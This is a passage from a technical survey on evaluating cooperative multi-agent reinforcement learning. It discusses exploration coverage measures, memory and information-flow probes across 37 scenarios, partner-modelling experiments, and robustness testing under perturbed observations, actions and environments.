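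Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, made the widest comparison of measures. They used single agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with partial views, so their results bear on the measures and not on teamwork. They added four intrinsic rewards to PPO and ran five seeds of each:

- State Count pays $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ for reaching a state visited $N(s)$ times so far.
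- The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) pays for outcomes that the agent's own model failed to predict.
- Maximum Entropy pays for random choices of action.
- DIAYN first trains ten "skills" that lead to states a classifier can tell apart, and then trains the agent on the task.

When the agents received a compact description of each visible tile, State Count learned the tasks fastest and covered the grid quickly, so its coverage was consistent with its return. But in three of the four environments DIAYN had the widest coverage once it moved on to the task, and it generally had the worst return, so ranking the methods by coverage would have put the least successful one first. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DIAYN, which spent 25 million of its 40 million frames without the task's reward.

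None of these studies reports two policies with matching returns and different coverage. The rovers trained with CCL and with the mixture come closest, since their search patterns differ visibly, but Aydeniz and colleagues didn't test whether the final returns were equal. In one sparse-reward battle in *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026), MAPPO with a moderate bonus for random actions eventually won about as often as MAPPO with random network distillation (RND), which rewards reaching unfamiliar states. An evaluator might want to know whether the two searched the map differently, but Lee and colleagues compare them by win rate, which doesn't show that.

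### Ways to misread the measures

Moving at random raises policy entropy but covers little ground. On a long corridor, a robot that steps left or right at random has a policy entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, and visits about 11 different cells in 50 steps, while one that always walks the same way has an entropy of 0 and visits 51. Kayal and colleagues found the same mismatch in MiniGrid. Agents trained with State Count covered the grid most evenly even though their policy entropy fell quickly, while agents trained with Maximum Entropy sometimes got stuck in one part of the grid.

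The evaluator also has to decide whether agents sample their actions or always take the most probable one. In a deterministic building, six copies of a policy that always takes its most probable action would all follow the same route. The orchard control covered as much as it did partly because its policies sampled their actions.

Visitation entropy can also be low because a robot is waiting for a good reason. A robot that spends 10 steps searching ten cells and 40 steps waiting at the door has an entropy of only 1.39 bits over the whole episode. If it paced instead of waiting, its entropy would rise but the team would gain nothing. It is better to measure entropy only over the search steps, or to rely on coverage, which waiting doesn't lower.

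Pooling episodes can also hide how little a team searches in each one. A team that doesn't know where the key is might send both robots left in half its episodes and both right in the other half. Over many episodes it visits all 20 cells, and its pooled entropy is 4.32 bits, the same as Team A's, but it searches only 10 cells in any one episode. The evaluator should compute team coverage for each episode and then average, and should be wary of heat maps that combine many episodes.

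Coverage depends heavily on what counts as a state. If the evaluator counts wings instead of cells, Team C covers two out of two and looks as thorough as Team A. If the evaluator counts combinations of the two robots' positions, the wings contain 400, and a 50-step episode can include at most 51, so even a perfect search scores below 13%. A state definition can also leave out relevant information. Cao and colleagues describe a MiniGrid state by the agent's position and direction, which would miss whether the agent is carrying a key. For a search task, the best unit is usually the thing the team has to find or inspect. In one simulated inspection of the orchard, six routes trained without CoverShare's credit scheme followed the roads and brought no persimmon rows into view, so they would score zero if the evaluator counted rows.

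Counting distinct observations can mismeasure exploration when agents see only part of the environment. In a large empty room, many positions look identical to an agent that sees only nearby tiles, so they count as one place. But an agent that turns on the spot near a door collects several new observations without going anywhere. Kayal and colleagues therefore report coverage of observations and of positions separately. Their observation score is relative to the best method in the comparison, so an agent can score 100% without having seen everything. An evaluator with a simulator can avoid most of these problems by logging the true state, even though the agents can't see it.

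A good policy should cover little ground once it knows where the goal is. In MiniGrid's empty room the goal never moves, so a trained agent should walk straight to it, and wide coverage would be a fault. The two robots do need to search, but only until one of them finds the key. If the key is equally likely to be in any cell and the robots search in order, the robot in the key's wing will find it after 5.5 cells on average. Team A then covers about 15.5 cells instead of 20. If some cells were likelier than others, a team that searched those first would cover even fewer. The table above therefore assumes a building without a key. Until a robot finishes its wing, it sees the same things in this test as in an ordinary episode with the key in the other wing.

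Time to first reward can also mislead, because some runs never find the reward. Kayal and colleagues enter the full budget of 40 million frames for those runs. On a key-and-door task with image observations, DIAYN's first phase has a mean of 32.0 million frames and a standard deviation of 17.9 million. These values are consistent with four runs that never found the reward and one that found it after about 17,600 frames, in which case the mean doesn't represent any of the runs. It is clearer to report how many runs found the reward and the times for those that did.

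An agent can also find the reward once without learning to return to it. On a larger key-and-door task, Maximum Entropy first collected the reward after 0.59 million frames on average, compared with 1.09 million for ICM. But Maximum Entropy took 3.30 million frames to reach the third reward, compared with 1.68 million for ICM. The results vary widely across the five runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the third reward is better evidence of learning than the first, which may be an accident.

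### Does wider exploration make a policy sturdier?

A team that has explored the right wing in training might cope better if something later forces it to go there, because a method that never visits certain states has no experience to learn from in those states.

Visiting an area teaches an agent little unless something useful follows. If the robots wander into the right wing early in training but never finish the task from there, they have only the exploration bonus to learn from. Later training can also erase what they learned, as the forgetting in Pratticò and colleagues' baselines suggests. Exploring widely with one set of teammates also gives an agent no experience with others.

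The studies above mostly assume the link or measure something else. Kayal and colleagues say that diverse skills help robustness, but their experiments measure returns, coverage, entropy and time to reward, and don't test a finished policy under changed conditions. Kölle and colleagues call the β agents' policies more stable because their results vary less between episodes of the same game. Aydeniz and colleagues write that CCL generalises across domains, by which they mean that it works when they train new teams in each domain. Pratticò and colleagues show that their pretrained policies are good starting points for learning new tasks, but this involves further training.

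Cao and colleagues come closest to testing frozen policies under new conditions, since they trained on routes of 40 actions and tested on routes of up to 120. Coverage rose, but it also rose for every other method, and a longer route in the same orchard is a mild change. Lee and colleagues study both exploration and transfer to unfamiliar battles, but in separate experiments, so their results don't show how the two are related. Higher entropy bonuses are associated with better robustness in PPO-type methods, but the bonus changes how random the policy is as well as which places it visits, so this isn't direct evidence about coverage.

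A direct test would need fairly few resources. An evaluator could train many teams with the same method and the same bonus, record which states each run visited in training, and select finished policies whose returns pass an equivalence test. In the two-robot building, these would be teams that now always go left, some of which spent a lot of time in the right wing during training and some hardly any. The evaluator would then start both groups in the right wing, with the key there, and compare how often they succeed. If the teams with more experience of that wing do no better, wide exploration in training gave them no lasting benefit in that situation.

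## Testing whether agents use what they see, remember and learn from teammates

Coverage and clash counts come from a log of where the agents went and what they did. Neither these counts nor a high return in a partially observable task shows what the agents were reacting to.

In the two-robot building, a team could score 1 without looking at anything. Suppose both robots start in the corridor, and trying to pick up a key in an empty cell does nothing. One robot walks through the left wing, tries to pick up a key in every cell and walks back to the door, while the other does the same on the right. This takes each robot about 30 steps plus the walk along the corridor, well within the limit of 50. The key's position is hidden and random, but this fixed sequence of actions works wherever the key is. But if something delayed one robot by a few steps, all its later actions would happen in the wrong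 cells.

### Taking away the observations

The simplest tests remove information and measure how much return the team loses. A memoryless policy receives only the current observation. A blind policy receives no observation. An open-loop policy is given only the time step and which agent it controls, so it can only play back a schedule of actions.

An evaluator can train new policies without the information to see whether the task requires it, or blank the input of a finished policy to see whether that policy relies on it. The second test is more useful for comparing finished teams. But a policy that has never received a blank observation may fail just because the input is unfamiliar. Replacing the input with a real observation from the same time step of another episode avoids most of this problem.

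If an environment always starts in the same state and responds to actions deterministically, some fixed sequence of joint actions is as good as any policy. Ellis, Cook and colleagues used this fact in *SMACv2* (2023) to test the original StarCraft benchmark, training open-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX, which act without observations. On several maps, open-loop MAPPO won as often as MAPPO with observations. On others, such as a battle of 27 units against 30, it won less often but still had a high win rate. On four of the 14 maps, neither method learned a good open-loop policy.

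Ellis and colleagues also trained a model to predict QMIX's value for the whole team from the time step alone, with every feature of the battle hidden. On all maps but one, the model's typical error was below 12% of the average value.

These results led to SMACv2, a redesign that randomises the units on each team and their starting positions. It also uses StarCraft's own sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range of 2. Open-loop MAPPO could not learn a good policy on any of SMACv2's 15 maps.

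Randomness can force agents to look at the battle without making them depend on each other. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice, and the other agent can't see or infer it. They made a variant of SMACv2 in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to keep seeing it. In the hardest setting, that agent's teammates never see the enemy, and QMIX and MAPPO struggled to reach even modest win rates. When all agents could see every enemy in range, the methods came close to solving some maps.

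In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained blind agents that weren't even given the time step. At every step of their Prediction Game, each of four agents picks an action and guesses what the others will pick, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the guesses. Agents that could see their neighbours' previous actions scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without. Blind agents still scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without, because they had settled on simple patterns that were easy to predict without looking. These patterns failed with new partners.

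The same networks could use memory when the task required it. Tessera and colleagues trained agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle from a random starting point. The recurrent agents learned to predict these partners, while the memoryless agents did worse and the blind agents failed.

### Comparing policies with and without memory

In their February 2026 paper, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera and colleagues turned these ideas into a set of six measurements. The first is the gap in average return between recurrent policies and memoryless ones, also called feed-forward (FF):

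$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}})$$

They pair training runs that share a method and a seed, then apply a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. A clearly positive gap means that policies with a recurrent network earned more, but it doesn't prove that they did so because they used memory of past observations.

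A recurrent network may simply be easier to train on a given task. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained single agents to control simulated bodies. On two tasks, recurrent agents that saw only positions outperformed memoryless agents that saw the full state. The memoryless agents weren't missing any information, so the recurrent agents' advantage must have come from the network or its training. Network width and the number of parallel simulators also changed the results.

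Tao and colleagues therefore recommend checking that agents with more information do better when everything else is held equal. Their clearest example is the game Battleship. At the lowest level of information, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. At the second level, it also sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would contain. The full state also shows the ships. An agent that learns to remember should approach the score of the agent with the grid. In the two-robot building, the equivalent of the grid would be a list of the cells each robot has searched.

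Recurrent policies can also gain an advantage by counting steps. A memoryless policy lacks this information unless its observation includes a clock. In 2023, open-loop MAPPO matched the version with observations on the maps 2s3z and 3s5z. In the 2026 results, memory improved the return on both maps, but the later study used SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the benchmark, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Adding the time step to the memoryless policy's observation would show how much of the gap comes from counting.

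The lack of a gap is ambiguous too. On one task with a simulated four-legged robot, the recurrent policies did much worse, with a median difference of −1,028. A recurrent network can in principle learn to ignore its memory, which suggests that the recurrent policies were harder to train. In two-player Hanabi, the gap was only 0.279 points out of 25 and wasn't significant. The observation included the entire discard pile, so the players had less to remember, and Tessera and colleagues also think that IPPO and MAPPO didn't use memory well.

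### Five measures of dependence

The other five measurements use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the same measure of spread as in visitation entropy, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. The conditional version, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is how much further $Y$ reduces the entropy of $X$ when $Z$ is already known. Dividing each measure by the entropy of the action before the extra information is known gives a fraction between 0 and 1.

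**Observation-action relevance (OAR)** measures how well agent $i$'s current observation $O_t^i$ predicts its action $A_t^i$:

$$\text{OAR} = I(O_t^i; A_t^i)$$

The higher the value, the more the agent reacts to what it sees at that moment, rather than acting on memory, on a schedule or at random.

**History-action relevance (HAR)** measures how much the agent's history $H_t^i$ adds to that prediction:

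$$\text{HAR} = I(H_t^i; A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$$

Suppose a robot in the corridor goes left if it hasn't searched the left wing and goes to the door if it has. Both cases are equally common, and the corridor looks the same in both, so the observation leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action. The robot's history removes all of it, so HAR at that spot is 1 bit, or 100% of the remaining uncertainty. If a memoryless robot chose between the two actions at random, the uncertainty would also be 1 bit, but its history wouldn't help and HAR would be 0. A robot that only counts steps can also have a high HAR.

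**Private information flow (PIF)** measures how much agent $i$'s history and observation help to predict agent $j$'s action, beyond what $j$'s own history and observation already reveal:

$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I(x_t^i;\ A_t^j \mid x_t^j)$$

Here $x_t^i$ is all the information agent $i$ has at step $t$, namely its past observations and actions ($\tau_{t-1}^i$) and its current observation.

Tessera and colleagues take a high value as a sign that one agent's private knowledge is relevant to another's actions. A value near 0 means agent $i$ offers no extra help in predicting agent $j$.

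**Action-action coupling (AA)** measures how closely two agents' choices at the same step are linked, beyond what their current observations explain:

$$\text{AA} = I(A_t^i; A_t^j \mid O_t^i, O_t^j)$$

The value is high if two robots with identical views reliably choose opposite wings, for example by taking turns from one episode to the next. It is 0 if, given what both robots see, knowing one robot's choice doesn't help predict the other's.

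**Directed action information (DAI)** measures how much agent $i$'s past helps to predict agent $j$'s next action, beyond $j$'s own past, averaged over the episode:

$$\text{DAI}_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau_{t-1}^i;\ A_t^j \mid \tau_{t-1}^j)$$

This formula leaves out $j$'s current observation, so a message that $i$ has just sent to $j$ can count towards the value. A high value is consistent with $i$ influencing $j$ over time, and a low value means $i$'s past adds little information.

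### Results from 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues trained recurrent and memoryless versions of IPPO and MAPPO, with ten seeds each, on 37 scenarios. They estimated the five measures from recorded episodes, then again after shuffling each agent's actions within every episode to get a baseline. They counted a property as present if the real value exceeded the average shuffled value for at least one agent under at least one training method. They counted memory as beneficial only if there was a significant gap in return and the recurrent policies had an HAR above the baseline.

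| Environment | Memory improves return | Teammate's information helps prediction (PIF) | Same-step coupling (AA) | Dependence over time (DAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
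| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **16 of 37** | **26 of 37** | **24 of 37** | **30 of 37** |

(In MaBrax, each agent controls part of a simulated body.)

HAR exceeded the shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved the return in only 16 (43%). Agents can therefore carry information from the past that doesn't help them score. Memory helped in all 15 particle and StarCraft-style scenarios but in only one of the other 22, so the overall percentage would change a lot with a different mix of environments.

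Tessera and colleagues regard their Overcooked result as the best support for their method. PIF was above the baseline in 20% of layouts in the first version of Overcooked, where both cooks see everything, and in 82% of layouts in the second, which is designed to hide information from individual cooks.

Agents trained with the same method, recurrent MAPPO, behaved differently across the three particle tasks. DAI was highest in Speaker-Listener, where one agent sees the goal and can only send short messages to another that moves. HAR and PIF were highest in Spread, where the agents have to cover different landmarks without messages. HAR was lowest in Reference, where a wide message channel makes the goal available at every step, so there is less to remember.

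Tessera and colleagues also tested whether OAR predicts sensitivity to noisy observations. They took memoryless IPPO policies for Spread and Reference and added random noise to each observation feature in proportion to its normal variation. At the highest noise level, the signal's variance was four times the noise's. Performance fell more in Spread, which had the higher OAR. This is consistent with its agents relying more on their observations, but the two tasks also differ in their goals, rewards and messages. Noise tests on many policies trained for the same task would be much stronger evidence.

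### Some of these values should be zero

Memoryless policies provide a check on the method. They choose actions from the current observation alone, so the history can't add anything once the observation is known, and their true HAR is exactly 0. Yet on the four-legged robot, memoryless IPPO had a normalised HAR of 0.46, while recurrent IPPO had 0.02. The finding that HAR exceeded the baseline in all 37 scenarios uses the highest result across training methods, including memoryless ones, so it isn't good evidence that agents used their history in every scenario.

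PIF has an even more basic problem. Each agent in a Dec-POMDP acts on its own history and observation, and if the agents draw their random numbers independently,

$$\Pr(A_t^j \mid x_t^j, x_t^i) = \pi_j(A_t^j \mid x_t^j)$$

Agent $i$'s information cannot improve this prediction, so PIF as defined is 0 for every such team, however well its agents share information. Estimates can still be positive because the estimator works with limited data and approximate histories. For memoryless policies, it uses only the last few observations and actions.

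The difference between the two versions of Overcooked may still reflect a difference in how agents' information is related, but it doesn't measure the quantity in the definition. The second version also had more chances to pass, because Tessera and colleagues tested four types of policy there and only two in the first. If each type had the same independent chance of passing, going from two to four would raise a rate of 20% to 36%, which would account for some but not most of the rise to 82%.

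Shuffling doesn't remove these errors. The software estimates HAR by comparing actions taken after similar observations. When many observations are possible, close matches are rare, so some of the current observation's effect can look like an effect of history. Shuffling the actions breaks their link with both the current observation and the past, so this error is missing from the baseline, which can therefore be too low. Shuffling actions only among steps with nearly the same observation would be better. An evaluator should also report the score of a memoryless policy, since any value above 0 must be error.

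### Passing by chance

Even an unbiased estimate would often exceed the average of its shuffled copies. If an agent's actions are pure noise, the real and shuffled data are alike, so the real value will be above that average about half the time. With four types of policy, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%. Taking the highest value over several agents can raise this chance further if the same isn't done for the baseline. The published rates for PIF, AA and DAI are between 65% and 81%, so this calculation doesn't describe the real data exactly, but it does show that a pass is weak evidence.

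An example in the documentation for the group's software, *dec pomdp diagnostics* on PyPI, generates 1,200 steps of random observations and coin-flip actions for two agents. PIF is 0.0377 against a baseline of 0.0355, and DAI is 0.0365 against 0.0360. Under the paper's rule, these agents would show both information flow and coordination over time. The software rejects both findings because it requires a margin of 0.01 by default, a condition the paper doesn't mention.

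AA passed in every Overcooked V1 layout, but its normalised values were only 0.01 to 0.02, so one agent's action explained at most about 2% of the remaining uncertainty about the other's. IPPO also had an AA value of 0.01 on the five-unit SMACv2-style map, where AA did not pass. The difference between passing in all the Overcooked V1 layouts and in none of the SMACv2-style maps is therefore very weak evidence of how closely the agents coordinate.

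Different estimates can reverse the order of two environments. In the 2025 paper, the information shared between observations and actions was 69% of its maximum in Hanabi and about 22% on the five-unit map. In the 2026 paper, the shares for IPPO were about 11% in Hanabi and 31% on the map. The later paper divides by the actual entropy of the actions, which can't be larger than the maximum, so that change alone could only have raised the figures. The PyPI page warns that the estimator can smooth too heavily when there are many actions and large observations. Hanabi has both, so this may partly explain the reversal.

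Tessera and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They say that their estimators are biased in small samples, that the probes describe only the policies they trained, and that nobody should treat the results as a strict pass or fail. Taking the maximum over agents and methods makes a finding of absence more cautious, as they intend, but it also makes a finding of presence weaker.

A stricter rule would count how many shuffled values are at least as high as the real one. With $m$ shuffles, of which $b$ are at least as high, the p-value is

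$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The software uses five shuffles by default, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, and a few hundred would give a steadier result. The evaluator should take the maximum over agents and methods in each shuffled copy too, to keep the comparison fair. This would deal with chance, but not with a biased baseline or effects too small to matter.

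### Intervening on memory and teammates

More fundamentally, these probes measure dependence, not cause. In its decision rule, the paper describes a high DAI as a sign of "genuine causal influence", but it later explains that its measures don't establish causation. Two robots that follow the same timetable can seem to influence each other, since each one's position reveals the time and therefore the other's next move. The limbs of a walking robot similarly move in a shared rhythm, which may partly explain why all five MaBrax tasks passed the DAI test, even though the 2025 paper found that blind agents could earn non-trivial returns in some of them.

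An evaluator who has the trained networks can test directly what causes the agents' actions. To test memory, they can find two moments with the same observation but different histories, swap the recurrent networks' memories, and compare the action probabilities before and after the swap, without estimating mutual information. Suppose a robot has just finished searching the right wing, and the evaluator replaces its memory with one from the start of a search. If the robot searches the wing again instead of going to the door, it was relying on its memory. Repeating the swap over many episodes shows how much return the team loses.

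Testing whether an agent learns from its teammate means changing the teammate while keeping the task the same. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues did this in Overcooked for *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025). They trained an agent with partners that were fast at preparing ingredients, serving soup, both or neither, and let the agent decide which job its partner did. With partners it hadn't met in training, a recurrent agent trained this way did better than a memoryless agent and a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. It was also more likely to give partners the job they were faster at.

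Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained a simple linear model to predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as the agent saw more of its partner. But they also improved for agents trained with only one partner and for agents that couldn't assign jobs, although the agents that couldn't assign jobs scored much lower. An agent's memory can therefore contain information about a partner even if the agent had no reason to learn to use it.

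Their adaptation experiment comes closer to testing whether the agent uses what it learns about its partner. Halfway through an episode, they replaced the partner with one that had the opposite strengths. An agent that relies on what it learns should start giving the new partner the other job after watching it work for a while.

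## Changing the environment, the observations and the actions

Swapping an agent's memory or partner shows what the agent relies on, but an evaluator has to run the team with slipping wheels, sensors that miss things or a new obstacle in the corridor to measure how much return it would lose under those conditions.

### Running a robustness test

The evaluator first freezes the policies and any running averages used to rescale observations, since these could otherwise adjust to the disturbance during the test. Papers on noisy sensors don't always do this. *SIGMA* (2026) compares methods on StarCraft maps and reports that methods which perform about equally well with little or no noise differ more as the noise grows. But it also shows learning curves from training under strong noise, so its results seem to describe how well each method learns with bad sensors. Teams trained with good sensors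 and then tested with bad ones might rank differently.

The next step is to list the changes expected in use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them by the part of the interaction that changes:

| What changes | Example for the two robots |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The robots start in a wing instead of the corridor |
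| The observations | A sensor sometimes misses the key |
| How chosen actions take effect | The wheels slip |
| How the environment responds | The door takes longer to open |
| The reward | The owner starts charging for battery use |

Wibowo and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness covers only the changes that someone tested. No method did best under every kind of change in the benchmarks they reviewed or in their own grid-world experiments, all of which used single agents. None of the studies they selected had tested altered observations or actions.

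A changed reward needs separate treatment because a frozen policy that can't observe its reward behaves the same whatever the reward is, so any change in its score comes from the scoring rule. The evaluator should also check that the task is still possible after the environment changes. For example, if a blocked corridor cuts off the key, every team fails.

The evaluator then varies one change at a time, over a range of strengths that starts at zero, and plots each team's success against the strength. Suppose Teams D and E always succeed in ordinary episodes. In both, one robot carries the key to the door, where its teammate is already waiting. Team D's carrier needs 30 successful moves and Team E's needs 40, out of 50 steps. If each move now fails with some fixed probability and the robot simply tries again, the binomial distribution gives the success rates:

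| Chance that a move fails | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team D | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Team E | 1 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Testing only at 0.1 would show almost no difference between the teams, and testing only at 0.5 would show a small one. At 0.3, Team D nearly always succeeds and Team E nearly always fails. Sparse reward makes such sudden drops in success rate likely, because slipping doesn't reduce a team's reward until the team runs out of time. Time to finish is a useful early warning here because it rises long before the success rate falls. It also differs between these two teams even without slipping.

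A different kind of change can favour a different team. Suppose a robot passes each cell once and its sensor misses the key with probability $q$. In Team A, only one robot passes the key, so the team's success rate falls from 0.5 to $0.5(1-q)$. In Team B, both robots search the left wing and the team misses a key there only if both sensors fail, so its success rate is $0.5(1-q^2)$. At $q = 0.5$, Team A scores 0.25 and Team B 0.375. Team B's duplicated search, which is wasteful when sensors are good, makes it less sensitive to sensor failures. Putting the key in the right wing more often favours Team A. If an evaluator averages over both kinds of change, the teams' ranking therefore depends on how many conditions of each kind were included.

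Estimating each point on a curve to within 0.05 takes about 385 episodes when the success rate is near 0.5, so testing four kinds of change at five strengths each takes about 7,700 episodes per policy. Twenty comparisons between identical teams at the 5% level will produce about one false difference on average, so the evaluator should retest any surprising result with new episodes.

Return can hide damage during a perturbation as well as in ordinary episodes. In *OmniPiano* (2026), several agents trained with IPPO control simulated hands that play the piano. With noise in the agents' observations of the hands and keys, the reward curves stayed largely within the normal variation between seeds. But the F1 score, which combines the share of played notes that were correct with the share of required notes that were played, fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. The reward in this task is dense, but a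 sparse reward can hide the same kind of damage. An evaluator should therefore record coverage, clashes and time to finish, along with the return, at every perturbation strength.

### A robustness score is also an average

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Mao and colleagues, defines the robustness of a fixed policy as its expected return under a set of perturbations. In the notation used so far,

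$$J^{\text{robust}}(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\left[\,J(\boldsymbol{\pi};\, u)\,\right]$$

Here $u$ is one perturbation, such as a particular level of sensor noise, $\mathcal{U}$ is the probability distribution over perturbations, and $J(\boldsymbol{\pi}; u)$ is the policy's expected return under $u$.

This is an average of averages, so it can hide a single condition in which the team always fails. With ten equally likely conditions, a team that succeeds 90% of the time in nine of them and never in the tenth has a robustness of 0.81. A team that succeeds 80% of the time in all ten scores 0.80 and ranks lower. If the tenth condition is a power cut, the owner may strongly prefer the second team.

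Some papers report the percentage of a team's normal performance that remains under a perturbation. This can also mislead, since a team that succeeds in 2% of episodes with or without noise keeps 100% of its performance. The success rate under the perturbation is clearer.

With only a few conditions, the evaluator can report every score and point out the lowest. With thousands of layouts, a better summary is the mean success rate on the worst few per cent of them, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *No Regrets* (2024) samples 10,000 random but solvable levels, runs the policy ten times on each to find the levels where it does worst, then runs it again on those and reports only the new results.

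The second run matters because some levels score badly only by chance. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) simulates 2,000 levels that all have a true success rate of 0.5, with four episodes on each. About a sixteenth of the levels produce four failures, and another quarter produce only one success. If the evaluator picks the worst quarter of levels and scores them on the same episodes, their average success rate is 0.19. Scoring them on separate episodes gives 0.49, close to the true rate. Both papers study single agents, but the arithmetic is the same for teams.

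The worst single episode is a poor measure of performance when reward is sparse. Li and colleagues score a team under changes to the environment by its worst result in 50 episodes, each with randomly drawn settings. This works tolerably for graded returns, but a team that succeeds 90% of the time under every setting has a 99.5% chance of failing at least once in 50 episodes, so it would usually get the same score as a team that always fails.

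### The largest study so far

Li and colleagues used 18 tasks. In six, two robot hands manipulate objects; in six, quadrotors fly in a swarm; and the other six involve traffic control and keeping the voltage steady in a power grid. They trained agents with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO (a variant of PPO for agents with different roles). Starting from default settings, they changed one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training) at a time, which gave 34 configurations, and trained each with five seeds.

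That makes $18 \times 34 \times 5 = 3{,}060$ policies. They evaluated each policy in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times with a perturbation present, and 13 times after restarting it from a state left by a perturbation. The 82,620 experiments in the abstract are these evaluations, not separate policies.

| Where the perturbation acts | Forms it takes | Who it affects | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, and two kinds of noise designed to do harm | All agents at strength 0.1, or one agent at 0.2 | 6 |
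| Actions | Random actions, and two kinds of actions designed to do harm | All agents at strength 0.1, or one agent at 0.2 | 6 |
| Environment | Random changes to settings such as obstacle size or power demand | Everyone | 1 |

The environment test mixes different kinds of settings. Some, such as the penalty for a collision or the scale of a reward, can change the return without changing what a frozen policy does. Another, the probability of sampling past experience from memory during training, shouldn't affect a frozen policy at all.

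### Does normal return predict robustness?

Policies with a higher return in ordinary episodes also tended to have a higher return under perturbations that did little damage. As the damage increased, ordinary return became a worse predictor of return under perturbation.

The study's figure of 0.85 is easy to misread. Li and colleagues first computed, for each kind of perturbation, the correlation between the policies' normal returns and their returns under that perturbation. They then compared those correlations with the percentage of performance that each perturbation destroyed. The 0.85 is the correlation in this second comparison, so it describes how steadily the link weakens as the damage grows. It is not the correlation between return and robustness. (The sign is positive, presumably because the analysis counts a loss as a negative change.)

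The trend was less clear for perturbed actions, where it was only 0.37 and not statistically significant, though it rose to 0.69 without MADDPG. For changes to the environment, the paper does give a direct correlation between normal return and robustness, of above 0.88.

The weakening of the correlation should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, each kind of perturbation was tested at a fixed strength, so "severity" compares different kinds (random with adversarial noise, and sensors with actions) rather than gradual increases in one kind. Second, a perturbation that ruins every policy pushes all the scores towards the minimum, where the remaining differences are mostly chance. The correlation would then fall even if the better policies were still slightly better.

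Even a strong correlation says little about teams whose returns already match. If the relationship is roughly linear with even scatter, policies with the same normal return still differ in robustness, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{matched}} = \sigma_{\text{all}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation of robustness across all the policies and $r$ is the correlation. At $r = 0.88$, matched policies keep about 47% of the original spread. The 3,060 policies include some with poor training settings, and much of the correlation may come from telling those apart from the good ones. An evaluator with two return-matched teams can't use that information, because their normal returns are the same.

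### Robustness to one change and to another

In the same study, robustness to one kind of perturbation, whether of the observations, the actions or the environment, did not reliably predict robustness to another kind. It was a much better predictor of robustness to other perturbations of the same kind. Li and colleagues describe the kinds as "uncorrelated", but their statistical test shows only that the correlations between kinds are lower than the correlations within them.

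They found a similar difference between perturbing every agent and perturbing one. They link it to earlier work on M3DDPG, a method that trains agents to withstand small perturbations to the whole team. In that work, the agents failed when one of them was strongly perturbed. In their own tests, though, they used a strength of 0.1 when perturbing all agents and 0.2 when perturbing one, and according to the appendix, one of the single-agent action tests replaced the agent's actions entirely. The difference they found could therefore come partly from strength. To separate the effect of strength from that of the number of agents, an evaluator should test one agent and all agents over the same range of strengths.

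Perturbing each agent in turn is also useful. In Team A, a faulty sensor on the left-hand robot makes the team miss only keys in the left wing. If one robot in a team does most of the task, a fault in that robot may make the team fail, while the same fault in its teammate has little effect. An average over the two would hide this difference.

No learning method was significantly more robust overall, but MADDPG was more robust to unreliable actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to unreliable observations. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to its actions throughout training. Its agents get used to actions that don't come out as intended, while the PPO methods become more deterministic as they converge. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their centralised critic, which is less convincing because MADDPG has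 one too.

### Training settings and the choice of checkpoint

On 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one hyperparameter mattered more than changing the learning method. Comparing two methods at their default settings therefore gives only weak evidence about which produces more robust teams.

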